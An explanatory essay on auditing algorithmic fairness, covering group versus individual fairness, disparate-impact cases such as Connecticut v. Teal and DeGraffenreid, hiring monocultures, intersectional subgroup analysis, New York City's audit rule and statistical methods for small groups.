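Binns's main example is college admissions. Suppose a college concludes that unfair obstacles lower the scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points on the SAT, a US admissions test. It could aim for equal admission rates, or it could use an individual measure that treats a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from another. Group and individual fairness appear to conflict when people compare equal rates with unadjusted scores, which belong to different rows of the table. According to Binns, the underlying disagreement is about the cause of the gap in scores.

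This works well for the interview example. If the employer believes that unjust obstacles lower the scores of group B members by ten points, a score of 75 from B is equivalent to 85 from A, and applicants with those scores both get interviews. A score of 84 from A is equivalent to 74 from B, and neither applicant gets an interview. An objection to these decisions should address whether ten points is the right adjustment.

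Binns also answers people who prefer individual fairness because they think it avoids judging anyone by a generalization. A model that satisfies individual fairness still gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features. To treat an applicant as a unique person, someone would have to consider circumstances that the model never receives, and Binns suggests that an organization committed to this should perhaps not use machine learning for the decision.

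I find three weaknesses when the argument moves from principles to measurements.

Calibration does not ensure that a model compares people by their unadjusted records. Suppose 80 percent of men and 70 percent of women in a bank's data repaid their loans. A model that gives every man a score of 0.8 and every woman a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated for both sexes. Yet it ignores each person's own repayment record and gives different scores to a man and a woman whose records are identical.

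Adjusting by group also assumes that the obstacles affected everyone in the group equally. A wealthy applicant from group B gains ten points while a poor applicant from group A gains none. An employer could instead adjust for the hardships each applicant faced, but the two groups' selection rates might still differ. People who agree that the gap is unjust could still have to choose between the measures.

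A system can pass one kind of check and fail the other even when nobody disagrees about causes, as GPT-5.4-mini did with its matched pairs of candidates. Binns argues persuasively that the two ideas of fairness can rest on the same values, but an auditor still needs to measure both when a system makes decisions about people. For a simulated survey, group accuracy usually matters more, because the simulation is rarely used to make decisions about the particular people whose descriptions it uses.

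### Connecticut v. Teal

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Four Black employees of a state welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years, but they failed a written test they had to pass to keep those positions. They sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination.

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates |
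|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.17%) | 206 (79.54%) |
| Won promotion | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |

The Black pass rate was about 68 percent of the white pass rate. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of adverse impact. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 42 percent of the Black candidates who had passed and 17 percent of the white ones. Black candidates therefore had the higher promotion rate overall, and the state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense.

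The Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids employers to classify employees in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race. The four employees had lost their chance to compete, and promoting other Black candidates did not restore it. If Black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 12 more of them would have reached the next stage. The ruling didn't prohibit the test, and Connecticut could still win by showing that the test measured skills a supervisor needed.

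Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had confused two kinds of claim. A disparate-treatment claim alleges intentional discrimination, while a disparate-impact claim alleges that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a group, whatever the employer's intent. Powell argued that employees who used group pass rates to prove their case couldn't stop the state from answering with group promotion rates. He also predicted that employers would abandon tests or turn to quotas, and noted that they could avoid the ruling by making the test score one factor in a single overall decision, which might lead to fewer promotions for Black candidates.

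Powell was right that the evidence concerned a group, since nobody could say which 12 of the 22 Black candidates who failed would otherwise have passed. The majority's position is narrower than individual fairness as Dwork and colleagues define it. If an arbitrary test had failed Black and white candidates at equal rates, these four employees would have had no disparate-impact claim. But the majority had the better argument about harm, because promoting 11 people did nothing for those the test had already eliminated. An auditor should therefore calculate rates at every stage that can eliminate someone. If software screens applicants before a manager interviews them, balanced hiring at the end doesn't show that the software was fair.

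Federal agencies have retreated from enforcing disparate-impact rules. A 2025 executive order put the doctrine under scrutiny. In July 2026 the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory unless the discrimination was intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Title VII remains in force, and private lawsuits such as the one against Workday don't depend on the agencies.

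A good overall result can also hide disparities in individual positions when one company screens applicants for many employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022 to employers that used pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Across all applications, its software recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90 that satisfies the four-fifths rule. When the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

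### When every employer rejects the same person

Even an audit of every position misses some harm. Suppose the same people apply to three employers, each of which rejects 20 percent of them. If the employers decide independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of applicants are rejected by all three. If the employers share one model and one cutoff, 20 percent are.

Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases. If every racial group also has a 20 percent rejection rate at every employer, group measures will show parity. Checking individual fairness at one employer won't help either, because a shared model can treat similar people alike and still reject the same people at every employer.

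Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) calls widespread reliance on the same algorithm a monoculture, by analogy with farming. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures its effect on individuals by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. A result of 1 means that people fail everywhere no more often than they would by chance. In the example above, the shared model gives 20 / 0.8 = 25.

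The 2022 study tested whether shared training data has this effect. Its models used US Census data to predict people's employment, income relative to the poverty line and health insurance coverage, and a wrong prediction counted as a failure. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their error rates were almost identical. The ratio was close to 1 for racial groups but higher for individuals, so an audit by race would have missed most of the effect. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed results. In the image tests, models built on the same pretrained model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch.

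Systems sometimes fail on the same cases because those cases are hard for anyone, not because of a flaw in the algorithms. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that dermatologists' mistakes partly predicted which cases several systems would all get wrong. It also found that improving the models mostly did not reduce these shared failures.

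The best evidence from real hiring comes from the pymetrics data, which track applicants across employers. Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10 percent from all four. Among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4 percent from all ten. Both figures are higher than independent decisions would produce. As a rough guide, the software rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average, and four independent decisions at that rate would reject about 3 percent of people from all four positions. This is partly because pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so a poor performance could affect several applications.

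The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But in the simulation, applicants would have needed to apply to 25 positions to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

It is harder to say how much of this the shared vendor caused. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. They found that repeated rejections there were as common as independent decisions would produce. But the résumés in that experiment were made about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers who shared no software might still reject many of the same people. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hiring without a common vendor would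 have produced independent outcomes.

Newer studies test language models. Elliot Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used real résumés and job descriptions to compare employers that share one model with employers that choose different ones. Using different models does not guarantee independent decisions. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona gave ten models from ten developers the same choices between two invented candidates in 76 occupations. For each pair, they varied one candidate's apparent race, sex and age, and asked each model 20 times. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time.

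About 1 percent of candidates would have met that definition if the models' preferences had been independent coin flips, and about half if all ten models had agreed perfectly. The actual figure was 5.6 percent for base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 17.3 percent for the same models after post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions. Most of the increase seems to come from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But exclusion rates after post-training differed between groups, ranging from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, and averaging 20.1 percent for older candidates and 14.5 percent for younger ones.

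These percentages don't estimate how many real applicants every employer would reject, because each choice had only two candidates, the profiles were less detailed than real résumés, and the models were fairly small. The age difference is more informative, because the researchers changed only the graduation date to signal age.

Being rejected by every employer isn't always unjust. As the 2022 study notes, every law firm may properly reject someone who hasn't passed the bar exam, and if there are more applicants than jobs, some people will go without. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) goes further and questions whether monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion. This doubt is more plausible for jobs than for interviews. With 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whichever software employers use, although a shared model might leave out the same ten each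 time. But the share of applicants who get no interviews can change a great deal, as in the three-employer example, where it rises from 0.8 to 20 percent.

An employer can't detect this from its own records, because they don't show what happened to its rejected applicants elsewhere. A vendor that screens for many employers can, and so can a regulator with access to the vendor's data. Either could calculate the share of people rejected everywhere, compare it with the share expected if employers decided independently, and check whether the reasons for rejection are relevant to the job.

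## Choosing the groups: who counts as a minority

An audit that compares groups can find harm only to the groups it compares. The choice of groups also determines who is in a minority, meaning a subgroup that makes up a small share of the population under study. A woman may be in a group that makes up half the population when an auditor divides people by sex, but only a tenth when the auditor also divides them by region.

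### One dataset, three verdicts

Suppose a state agency uses software to decide who gets a rent subsidy. A thousand people apply, all of them qualify, and the software approves 540. Three auditors divide the same applicants in different ways:

| Division | Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | Men | 500 | 270 | 54% |
| | Women | 500 | 270 | 54% |
| By region | Urban | 800 | 440 | 55% |
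| | Rural | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| By both | Urban men | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| | Urban women | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| | Rural men | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| | Rural women | 100 | 30 | 30% |

An auditor who divides applicants by sex finds no gap in approval rates, and neither group is a minority. Dividing them by region shows that rural applicants, a fifth of the total, have an approval rate 5 percentage points below that of urban applicants. Their rate is 91 percent of the urban rate, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. Dividing by both sex and region shows that the software rejected 70 percent of rural women, while rural men had the highest approval rate of any group.

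The regional result could lead the agency to the wrong remedy. Approving ten more rural men would raise the rural rate to 55 percent and close the gap without helping any rural women.

Studying the results by sex and by region more carefully wouldn't reveal how many rural women the software approved. Let *x* be that number. Given the totals for each sex and region, the software must also have approved 100 − *x* rural men, 270 − *x* urban women and 170 + *x* urban men. Every value of *x* from 0 to 100 fits those totals, so the results would look the same whether the software had approved every rural woman or none.

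The four-way division may also be too coarse. If 40 of the rural women are over 65 and the software refused them all, the other 60 have an approval rate of 50 percent, the same as urban men.

### Black women at General Motors

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), a federal district court in Missouri had to decide whether Black women could sue as a group of their own. Five Black women had challenged the "last hired, first fired" policy at General Motors' St. Louis plant. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit set out the facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired most of the others in 1973, so they were among the first to be laid off when a recession came in January 1974, and every Black woman in production lost her job.

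The district court examined sex and race separately. It rejected the sex claim because General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Those women were white, and some worked in the "cushion room," which made car seats and employed no Black women. The court accepted that the plaintiffs had a race claim but told them to pursue it through another lawsuit, which concerned race alone. It ruled that they could allege either kind of discrimination, "but not a combination of both."

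Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, used this case as her leading example of what she called a single-axis framework. If courts take white women's experience as the standard for sex discrimination and Black men's as the standard for race discrimination, the law protects Black women only when their experience matches one or the other. Crenshaw also pointed out that a white man who alleges reverse discrimination is combining race and sex too, since his employer may treat white women and Black men well. Yet she found no case in which a court had rejected such a claim for that reason.

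The appeals court did not fully accept the lower court's reasoning. It upheld part of the outcome on other grounds, following two new Supreme Court decisions, and sent part of the case back. Other courts, including in *Jefferies*, a 1980 case that Crenshaw cites, have since recognized that Black women can face discrimination specifically as Black women.

The district court feared that combining categories would create new protected classes without limit, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination." Auditors share this worry. Dividing people more finely also leaves fewer people in each group, which was a problem in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, as Crenshaw recounts. The court did not let Moore, a Black woman, represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove her case with statistics on Black women alone. It then counted only those it considered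 qualified. Even by Moore's preferred comparison, Black women were only two promotions short of the expected number, and the court was unwilling to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. Statistics on all women or all Black employees would have obscured Black women's results, but there were too few Black women to prove discrimination from their results alone.

### Error rates by sex and skin type

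The best-known technical demonstration of the same problem is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They classified the faces by skin type rather than race, because skin tone is what a camera records and it varies widely among people of the same race. The table gives the percentage of faces that each system got wrong:

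| System | Everyone | Women | Darker-skinned people | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 10.7 | 12.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 21.3 | 16.5 | 34.5 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 34.7 | 0.3 |

Unlike the invented subsidy data, these results show a clear gap when divided by gender or skin tone alone. But the overall error rate for women, about a fifth for IBM's system, greatly understates the rate for darker-skinned women and overstates the rate for lighter-skinned women, which was about 7 percent.

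All three companies soon released new versions. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Face++ and 17 percent for IBM. They also tested systems from two companies that weren't in the first audit, Amazon and Kairos, which got 31.4 percent and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women wrong. Public attention to a named group may have prompted the improvements, but the first three companies might have updated their systems anyway. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering tools that infer gender from faces. The systems in these audits are long out of date, so their error rates are no guide to current ones.

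### Broad labels

Even an auditor who combines race and sex depends on the categories in the records. American hospitals often record both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian." Suppose a risk score misses 6 percent of serious cases in one Asian subgroup and 22 percent in another that is a third the size of the first. The miss rate for Asian patients as a whole is 10 percent. If everyone else has the same rate, an audit by race will show no disparity.

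In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (2023), Rajiv Movva and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They evaluated five risk scores on three outcomes, using records of about 418,000 emergency department visits that divided patients into 26 detailed groups. The scores' performance differed significantly among detailed groups within the same broad racial group, often by more than it differed between broad groups. The detailed groups also differed in how often the outcomes occurred, in their recorded characteristics, and in how well those characteristics predicted the outcomes. An audit that uses the usual broad labels may therefore underestimate racial disparities, and no later analysis can recover distinctions that the hospital never recorded.

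### Leaving out groups under 2 percent

Some audit rules let auditors leave small groups out of the comparison. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor of a tool that selects candidates calculates the selection rate for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by that of the most selected category to get the impact ratio. But the auditor may skip this ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, an exception the department added after public comments on an earlier draft.

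The department illustrates the calculation with 2,571 invented applicants. Native American or Alaska Native women are the only combined category with an impact ratio below 0.80:

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men (most selected) | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
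| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Those 17 women make up 0.7 percent of the applicants, so an auditor could leave out their ratio, the only one that fails the four-fifths test. The single-attribute ratios, 0.98 for women and 0.85 for Native Americans, both pass. The auditor could also omit the ratio for Native Americans as a whole, since there are only 41 Native American applicants.

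When an auditor excludes a group under this exception, the employer must still publish the group's number of applicants, its selection rate and the auditor's reason for the exclusion, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. A ratio based on 17 people also warrants caution, because it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of these women.

However, a group's share of the data is a poor test of whether the group is large enough. In an audit of a million applicants, a category of 19,000 people falls below the threshold, even though that is enough people to estimate its selection rate very precisely. In the department's second example, categories of four people meet the threshold because four is 2.4 percent of the 168 applicants. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum percentage.

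Missing data leaves another gap. In the first example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must report that number, but not how many of them the tool selected.

The rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to the department's page on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) described the annual audit as a current requirement in August 2026 and reported no change to it, although a state audit had found serious weaknesses in the city's enforcement of the law. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

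### Legal categories and practical constraints

New York's rule takes its categories from a federal reporting form that covers sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can comply without checking how its software treats older or disabled applicants. Other laws concern different attributes. According to Cunningham and Witt, Illinois has since January 2026 prohibited employers' AI from using zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. An auditor there therefore has good reason to compare neighborhoods.

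Adding every attribute that might matter soon becomes unmanageable. The city's categories produce 14 combinations of sex and race. With five age bands, disability status and four regions, there would be 560.

One way to keep the list short is to ask what limits people's choices in the situation at hand. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, a proposal for validating simulated respondents, give the example of an electricity supplier that wants to know whether cheaper rates at certain hours will persuade people to charge their electric cars when renewable power is plentiful. Households with a charger at home can easily switch, but those that rely on public chargers may not be able to, whatever the price. Kutzner and colleagues conclude that access to a private charger is probably the most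 informative way to divide households, more so than simple demographics.

Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of households with a private charger would switch, and 10 percent of those without one would. If 80 percent of homeowners and 30 percent of renters have a charger, then 50 percent of homeowners and 25 percent of renters would switch. A simulation could reproduce both figures by treating all homeowners alike and all renters alike. It would pass an audit by housing status, but it would predict that 50 percent of homeowners without a charger would switch, five times the actual 10 percent.

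But an auditor who looked only at chargers could overlook who is harmed. Renters may lack a charger because their landlords won't install one. Comparing households with equal access would hide that disadvantage, much as comparing applicants within Berkeley's departments left out whatever had steered women toward the crowded ones. Kutzner and colleagues warn that overstating how readily low-income and renting households would switch could lead the supplier to adopt a tariff that mainly benefits others. It therefore makes sense to group households by charger access to find out where the simulation goes wrong, and by income and housing status to find out whom the mistakes affect.

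Audits sometimes need to separate situations as well as people, because pooling situations can mix opposite stereotypes. In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues asked five models from around 2023 to write short stories with one character in a powerful role and one in a subordinate role. In workplace stories, Asian women's share of the subordinate roles was 3.75 times their share of the powerful ones. In classroom stories, the ratio was 0.45, because the models more often made them the star student than the struggling one.

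### Self-described and inferred identity

After choosing the categories, an auditor has to decide who belongs in them. People can describe themselves, or someone can infer their identity from a name, a photograph or an address. If a system responds to the race a name suggests, as the models in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit did, that race is the relevant attribute, even if the applicant would report a different one. If the harm depends on people's lives, as when a medical risk score misses their symptoms or a simulation misstates their opinions, self-description is usually better.

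Inferring group membership works especially badly for small groups. Shieh and colleagues used prompts that didn't mention race or gender, so they inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and race from characters' names. They used fractional counting, which splits each name among races according to how likely each race is for that name. This is reasonable for estimating how many characters of each race appear in a large set of stories, but it can fail if an auditor uses it to compare how a system treats people.

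For example, suppose 1,000 applicants share a surname and 20 of them are Native American. A system rejects all 20, along with 30 percent of the other 980, or 314 applicants in total. Fractional counting treats every applicant with that name as 2 percent Native American, so it estimates a 31.4 percent rejection rate for Native Americans, the same as for everyone else with the name. The true rate for Native Americans is 100 percent. Harm to a minority would be easier to detect if its names were rare and distinctive than if they were common in the majority.

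Mixing labels from different sources can also make a group's rate inaccurate. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses a survey in which people reported their own race and ethnicity, and court records in which the source of the racial labels is unclear and the database's creator estimated who was of Hispanic descent. If an auditor divides a count from one source by a count from the other, some people may be counted in one group in the numerator and another in the denominator. A few such mismatches barely affect the rate for a large group but can badly distort it for a small one.

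### The reference population

A group's share depends on which population the auditor counts. In late 1973, Black women held 155 of about 8,500 jobs at General Motors' St. Louis plant, or 1.8 percent. According to figures presented to the appeals court, they made up nearly 22 percent of the metropolitan area's population. An auditor who counted only the plant's workers and excluded groups below 2 percent would leave out Black women, even though they were a large group in the city and almost missing from the plant.

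Neither figure is automatically the right standard. The city's population overstates the pool of likely workers, because not everyone wanted the work or could do it. The workforce reflects the company's past hiring, which was the subject of the complaint. Counting only applicants can also miss likely workers, since the plaintiffs said they would have applied years earlier if they had not expected discrimination. People deterred from applying don't appear in an applicant file, so training or auditing hiring software on that file won't reveal their absence.

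For generated text, Shieh and colleagues divided each group's share of the characters by its share of the population in the US Census. A ratio of 1 means that a group appears as often in the stories as in the census. The ratio was 0.10 for characters with nonbinary pronouns, and it ranged from 1.25 to 1.34 for White characters, depending on the subject of the stories. A smaller share of American schoolchildren than adults are White, so comparing classroom stories with schoolchildren would make the overrepresentation of White characters look larger.

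For simulated survey respondents, the reference population is the one the survey is about, such as Americans, likely voters or a company's customers, and the simulation needs data on that population. In some districts, Black Republicans make up a much smaller share of Republicans than of Black Americans, while in others they make up a larger share, so the same people may need separate checks in one study but not in another.

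### Minorities of opinion

People can also be in a minority because of what they think. Suppose 100 members of a group rate a policy from 1 to 5. Eighty give it a 4 and 20 give it a 1, for a mean of 3.4. A simulation of the group in which 60 respondents answer 3 and 40 answer 4 has the same mean but includes no strong opponents. This flattening can happen even when the auditor has chosen the demographic groups perfectly.

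No demographic label would pick out those 20 people, so the auditor should compare the share giving each answer within each group, as well as the mean. Kutzner and colleagues likewise recommend checking the spread of answers in each subgroup, partly to see whether minority positions keep their real share.

Treating the opponents as a group with its own error rate can mislead. Suppose a simulation gives the two answers in exactly the right proportions but assigns them to people at random. It will match the answers of 80 percent of the supporters and only 20 percent of the opponents, even though it underrepresents neither opinion.

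### Which groups researchers study

Research on how well language models represent people often leaves these choices unstated. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers available before December 2024. Some simulated people, while others tested how models wrote about people or tailored answers to them. Forty-two percent of the papers studied the United States, including 16 percent where this was identifiable only from categories such as "Republican." Another 36 percent didn't define a target population. On average, 38 percent of the papers that studied a demographic attribute didn't list the groups they had used.

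Only 22 percent of the papers included gender groups beyond male and female. Thirty-five percent included what the reviewers called diverse racial groups, which meant either that they covered Native Americans or Pacific Islanders or that they explicitly studied people outside the United States. These choices differed according to what the papers concluded:

| Share of papers that | Models are representative | Partly representative | Not representative |
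|---|---|---|---|
| Reported no results by group | 30% | 19% | 10% |
| Did not list their racial groups | 47% | 21% | 9% |
| Included diverse racial groups | 24% | 37% | 42% |
| Included genders beyond male and female | 11% | 30% | 22% |

Papers with favorable conclusions were the least likely to have studied the groups where problems seem most likely. Favorable conclusions were also most common among papers that didn't define a population. Forty-five percent of these papers concluded that models were representative, compared with 11 percent of those that studied people worldwide.

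This doesn't prove that leaving groups out caused the favorable conclusions. Researchers who already suspect a problem may be more likely to include the groups they worry about. Sen and colleagues also counted a paper as favorable if it tried to reduce a model's bias and succeeded, which is different from showing that the model portrays people accurately. And the papers with mixed results included more genders than the negative ones, so the gender figures don't follow a simple pattern. Still, readers who see a claim that a model represents "the population" have good reason to ask which population, and which groups the researchers checked.

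### Fixing the groups in advance

Kutzner and colleagues recommend choosing the groups based on the decision at stake, before looking at any simulated answers. Otherwise, in the subsidy example, an agency that had seen all three divisions could publish only the one by sex and truthfully report equal approval rates. A critic could keep dividing the applicants until, by chance, some small group looked badly treated.

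To prevent both, the auditor can write down the attributes, the exact categories, the source of the labels and the reference population before calculating any results. This record should include details that look minor, because moving an age boundary from 60 to 65, or merging two small groups after seeing that one has a poor result, can change which group fares worst. If the auditor intends to exclude groups below a certain size, the auditor should record that size beforehand too.

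Choosing groups in advance can miss some that matter, because people tend to list the groups they already know about. In the subsidy example, an auditor who chose only sex and region might never have examined rural women over 65 separately. The auditor can still look for such groups afterward, but should report that they were found later and check them on new data before treating the result as established.

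## Testing small groups and searching for groups nobody named

Suppose an audit finds that a benefits agency's software made the wrong decision about 9 of 30 Navajo-speaking applicants, an error rate of 30 percent. Another 30 applicants from the same group might have produced 6 errors or 13, even though the software hadn't changed. Auditors usually express this uncertainty as a 95 percent margin of error. For an observed rate *p* in a group of *n* people,

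margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

Here the margin is about 16 percentage points, so the true error rate could plausibly be from 14 to 46 percent. If the software's error rate for everyone else is 15 percent, the audit can't show whether the rate for Navajo speakers is about the same or about three times as high.

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many people. A margin of 5 points requires about 323 people from the group, and if the group makes up 1 percent of the population, a random sample would need about 32,000 people to include that many.

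The formula is unreliable when there are very few errors. If the software makes no mistakes about ten people, the formula gives a margin of zero. Yet software that is wrong about a quarter of the group would still get ten people right about 6 percent of the time. The Wilson interval, an alternative, gives a more sensible range of 0 to 28 percent.

### Learning more about a small group

The simplest remedy is oversampling, which means testing more members of a small group than a random sample would contain. An audit of 1,000 people could take 323 from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population and 677 from everyone else. The auditor then weights the two error rates by the groups' real shares, 0.01 and 0.99, to get the population-level figure. The majority's estimate loses little precision. At an error rate of 30 percent, its margin of error grows only from 2.9 to 3.5 points.

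Oversampling works only if the group has enough members and the auditor can identify them beforehand. An auditor testing a hiring model can invent as many applicants as they need, but a study of a company's past decisions is limited to the people who applied. In a simulated survey, adding respondents is easy but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the real group would answer.

When auditors have no more people to test, they tend to drop the smallest groups or merge them into a category such as "other," according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024).

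Partial pooling keeps the groups separate but pulls each group's rate toward the average, with small groups moving the most. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) uses it on health data because separate estimates can exaggerate the differences between small groups. In its simplest form,

pooled estimate = average + *k* × (group's rate − average), where *k* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²).

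Here *t* is how much a group's true rate typically differs from the average, and *s* is the typical size of the chance error in this group's observed rate. Suppose the average error rate is 10 percent, *t* is 5 points, and a system is wrong about 7 of the 25 people in one group, or 28 percent. With 25 people, *s* is about 6 points, so *k* is 0.41 and the pooled estimate is 17.4 percent. If the group had 400 people and the same observed rate, the estimate would be 26.5 percent.

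Pooled estimates are usually more accurate across many groups, but they make a group that is treated unusually badly look closer to average. The structured regression paper also draws on information from outside each group, and finds that its estimates are considerably more accurate than separate ones, even for groups of fewer than 25. Pooling can mislead if the auditor makes a wrong assumption about how attributes combine. In the earlier rent-subsidy example, the software approved 30 percent of rural women, but a model that only added the effects of sex and region would predict 50 percent. Auditors who pool should therefore publish the raw rates as well.

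### Correcting for many tests

Testing many groups produces false alarms. If a system treats 20 groups equally and the auditor runs an independent test on each, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Adding age, disability and region to New York's categories would produce 560 groups. Correcting for that many tests doubles every margin of error, so the auditor needs four times as many people in each group to keep the original precision. This is the biggest problem for small groups, whose margins were already wide.

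The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni. It starts from each test's p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the system treated everyone equally. The auditor ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with a limit of 0.05 × *i* / *m*. The auditor then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and flags that result and every one before it. The procedure is designed to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of the flagged results on average, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of having any false alarm.

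### What a test can detect at each group size

Many audits flag any gap above a fixed threshold, such as 10 points, whether a group has 10 members or 10,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that adjusts to the group's size. It compares a group's rate of favorable decisions with everyone else's and reports a violation only if a gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

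For large groups, they use the standard Wald test, which relies on averages behaving predictably in large samples. They require at least 30 favorable and 30 unfavorable decisions both inside and outside the group. For smaller groups, they use a Bayesian test. They start by treating every combination of rates as equally plausible, update this with the observed counts, and draw many pairs of rates that fit the data. If the middle 95 percent of the resulting gaps doesn't include zero, they report a violation.

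The researchers also worked out how extreme the results for a small group must be before the test can detect a disadvantage. In a group of ten, at least 6 people must be rejected if the system rejects 30 percent of people overall, 8 if it rejects 40 percent, and 9 if it rejects half. If the system rejects 90 percent of people, a group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them are rejected. Smaller groups fall in what Ferrara and colleagues call the "no-power" zone, where no result could count as evidence of a disadvantage. Even a system that rejected 90 percent of people at random would reject everyone in a group of 20 about 12 percent of the time.

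They compared their test with a 10-point threshold on two standard datasets, one about criminal defendants and one about income. They randomly split each dataset into training and test data 20 times and trained a new model each time. For one small group of defendants, the threshold signaled a violation in about half the splits, while the new test consistently found too little evidence of one. For one large group in the income data, the gap was below the threshold but too consistent to be chance.

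A result of "no violation" is therefore much weaker evidence of fairness for a group of 10 than for a group of 10,000. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a question of who bears the burden of proof. The paper sets a minimum level of performance that every group should get. Until the data show otherwise, an "optimist" presumes that the system meets this minimum, and a "pessimist" presumes that it doesn't.

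Suppose the minimum accuracy is 80 percent, and a system is correct for 70 percent of the people in a group. With 30 people, the range Himmelreich and colleagues use runs from 56 to 84 percent. The optimist passes the system because 80 percent is still possible, while the pessimist fails it. With 1,000 people, the range is 68 to 72 percent, so both fail it.

The optimist's rule could reward a company for testing as few people as possible. The optimist's score tended to rise as the researchers added data in their experiments, but they were also retraining the models, which improved with more data. A finished product doesn't improve when an outside auditor tests it on more people. The pessimist's rule is safer when a wrong decision could deprive someone of a home or medical treatment, although it will also fail some systems that work well for small groups.

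### Gaps that chance creates

Chance also distorts figures that summarize several groups. If ten groups of 30 people all have a true error rate of 30 percent, the gap between the highest and lowest observed rates will average about 26 percentage points. The worst-group figure also tends to overstate that group's true error rate, because a group often ranks worst partly by chance.

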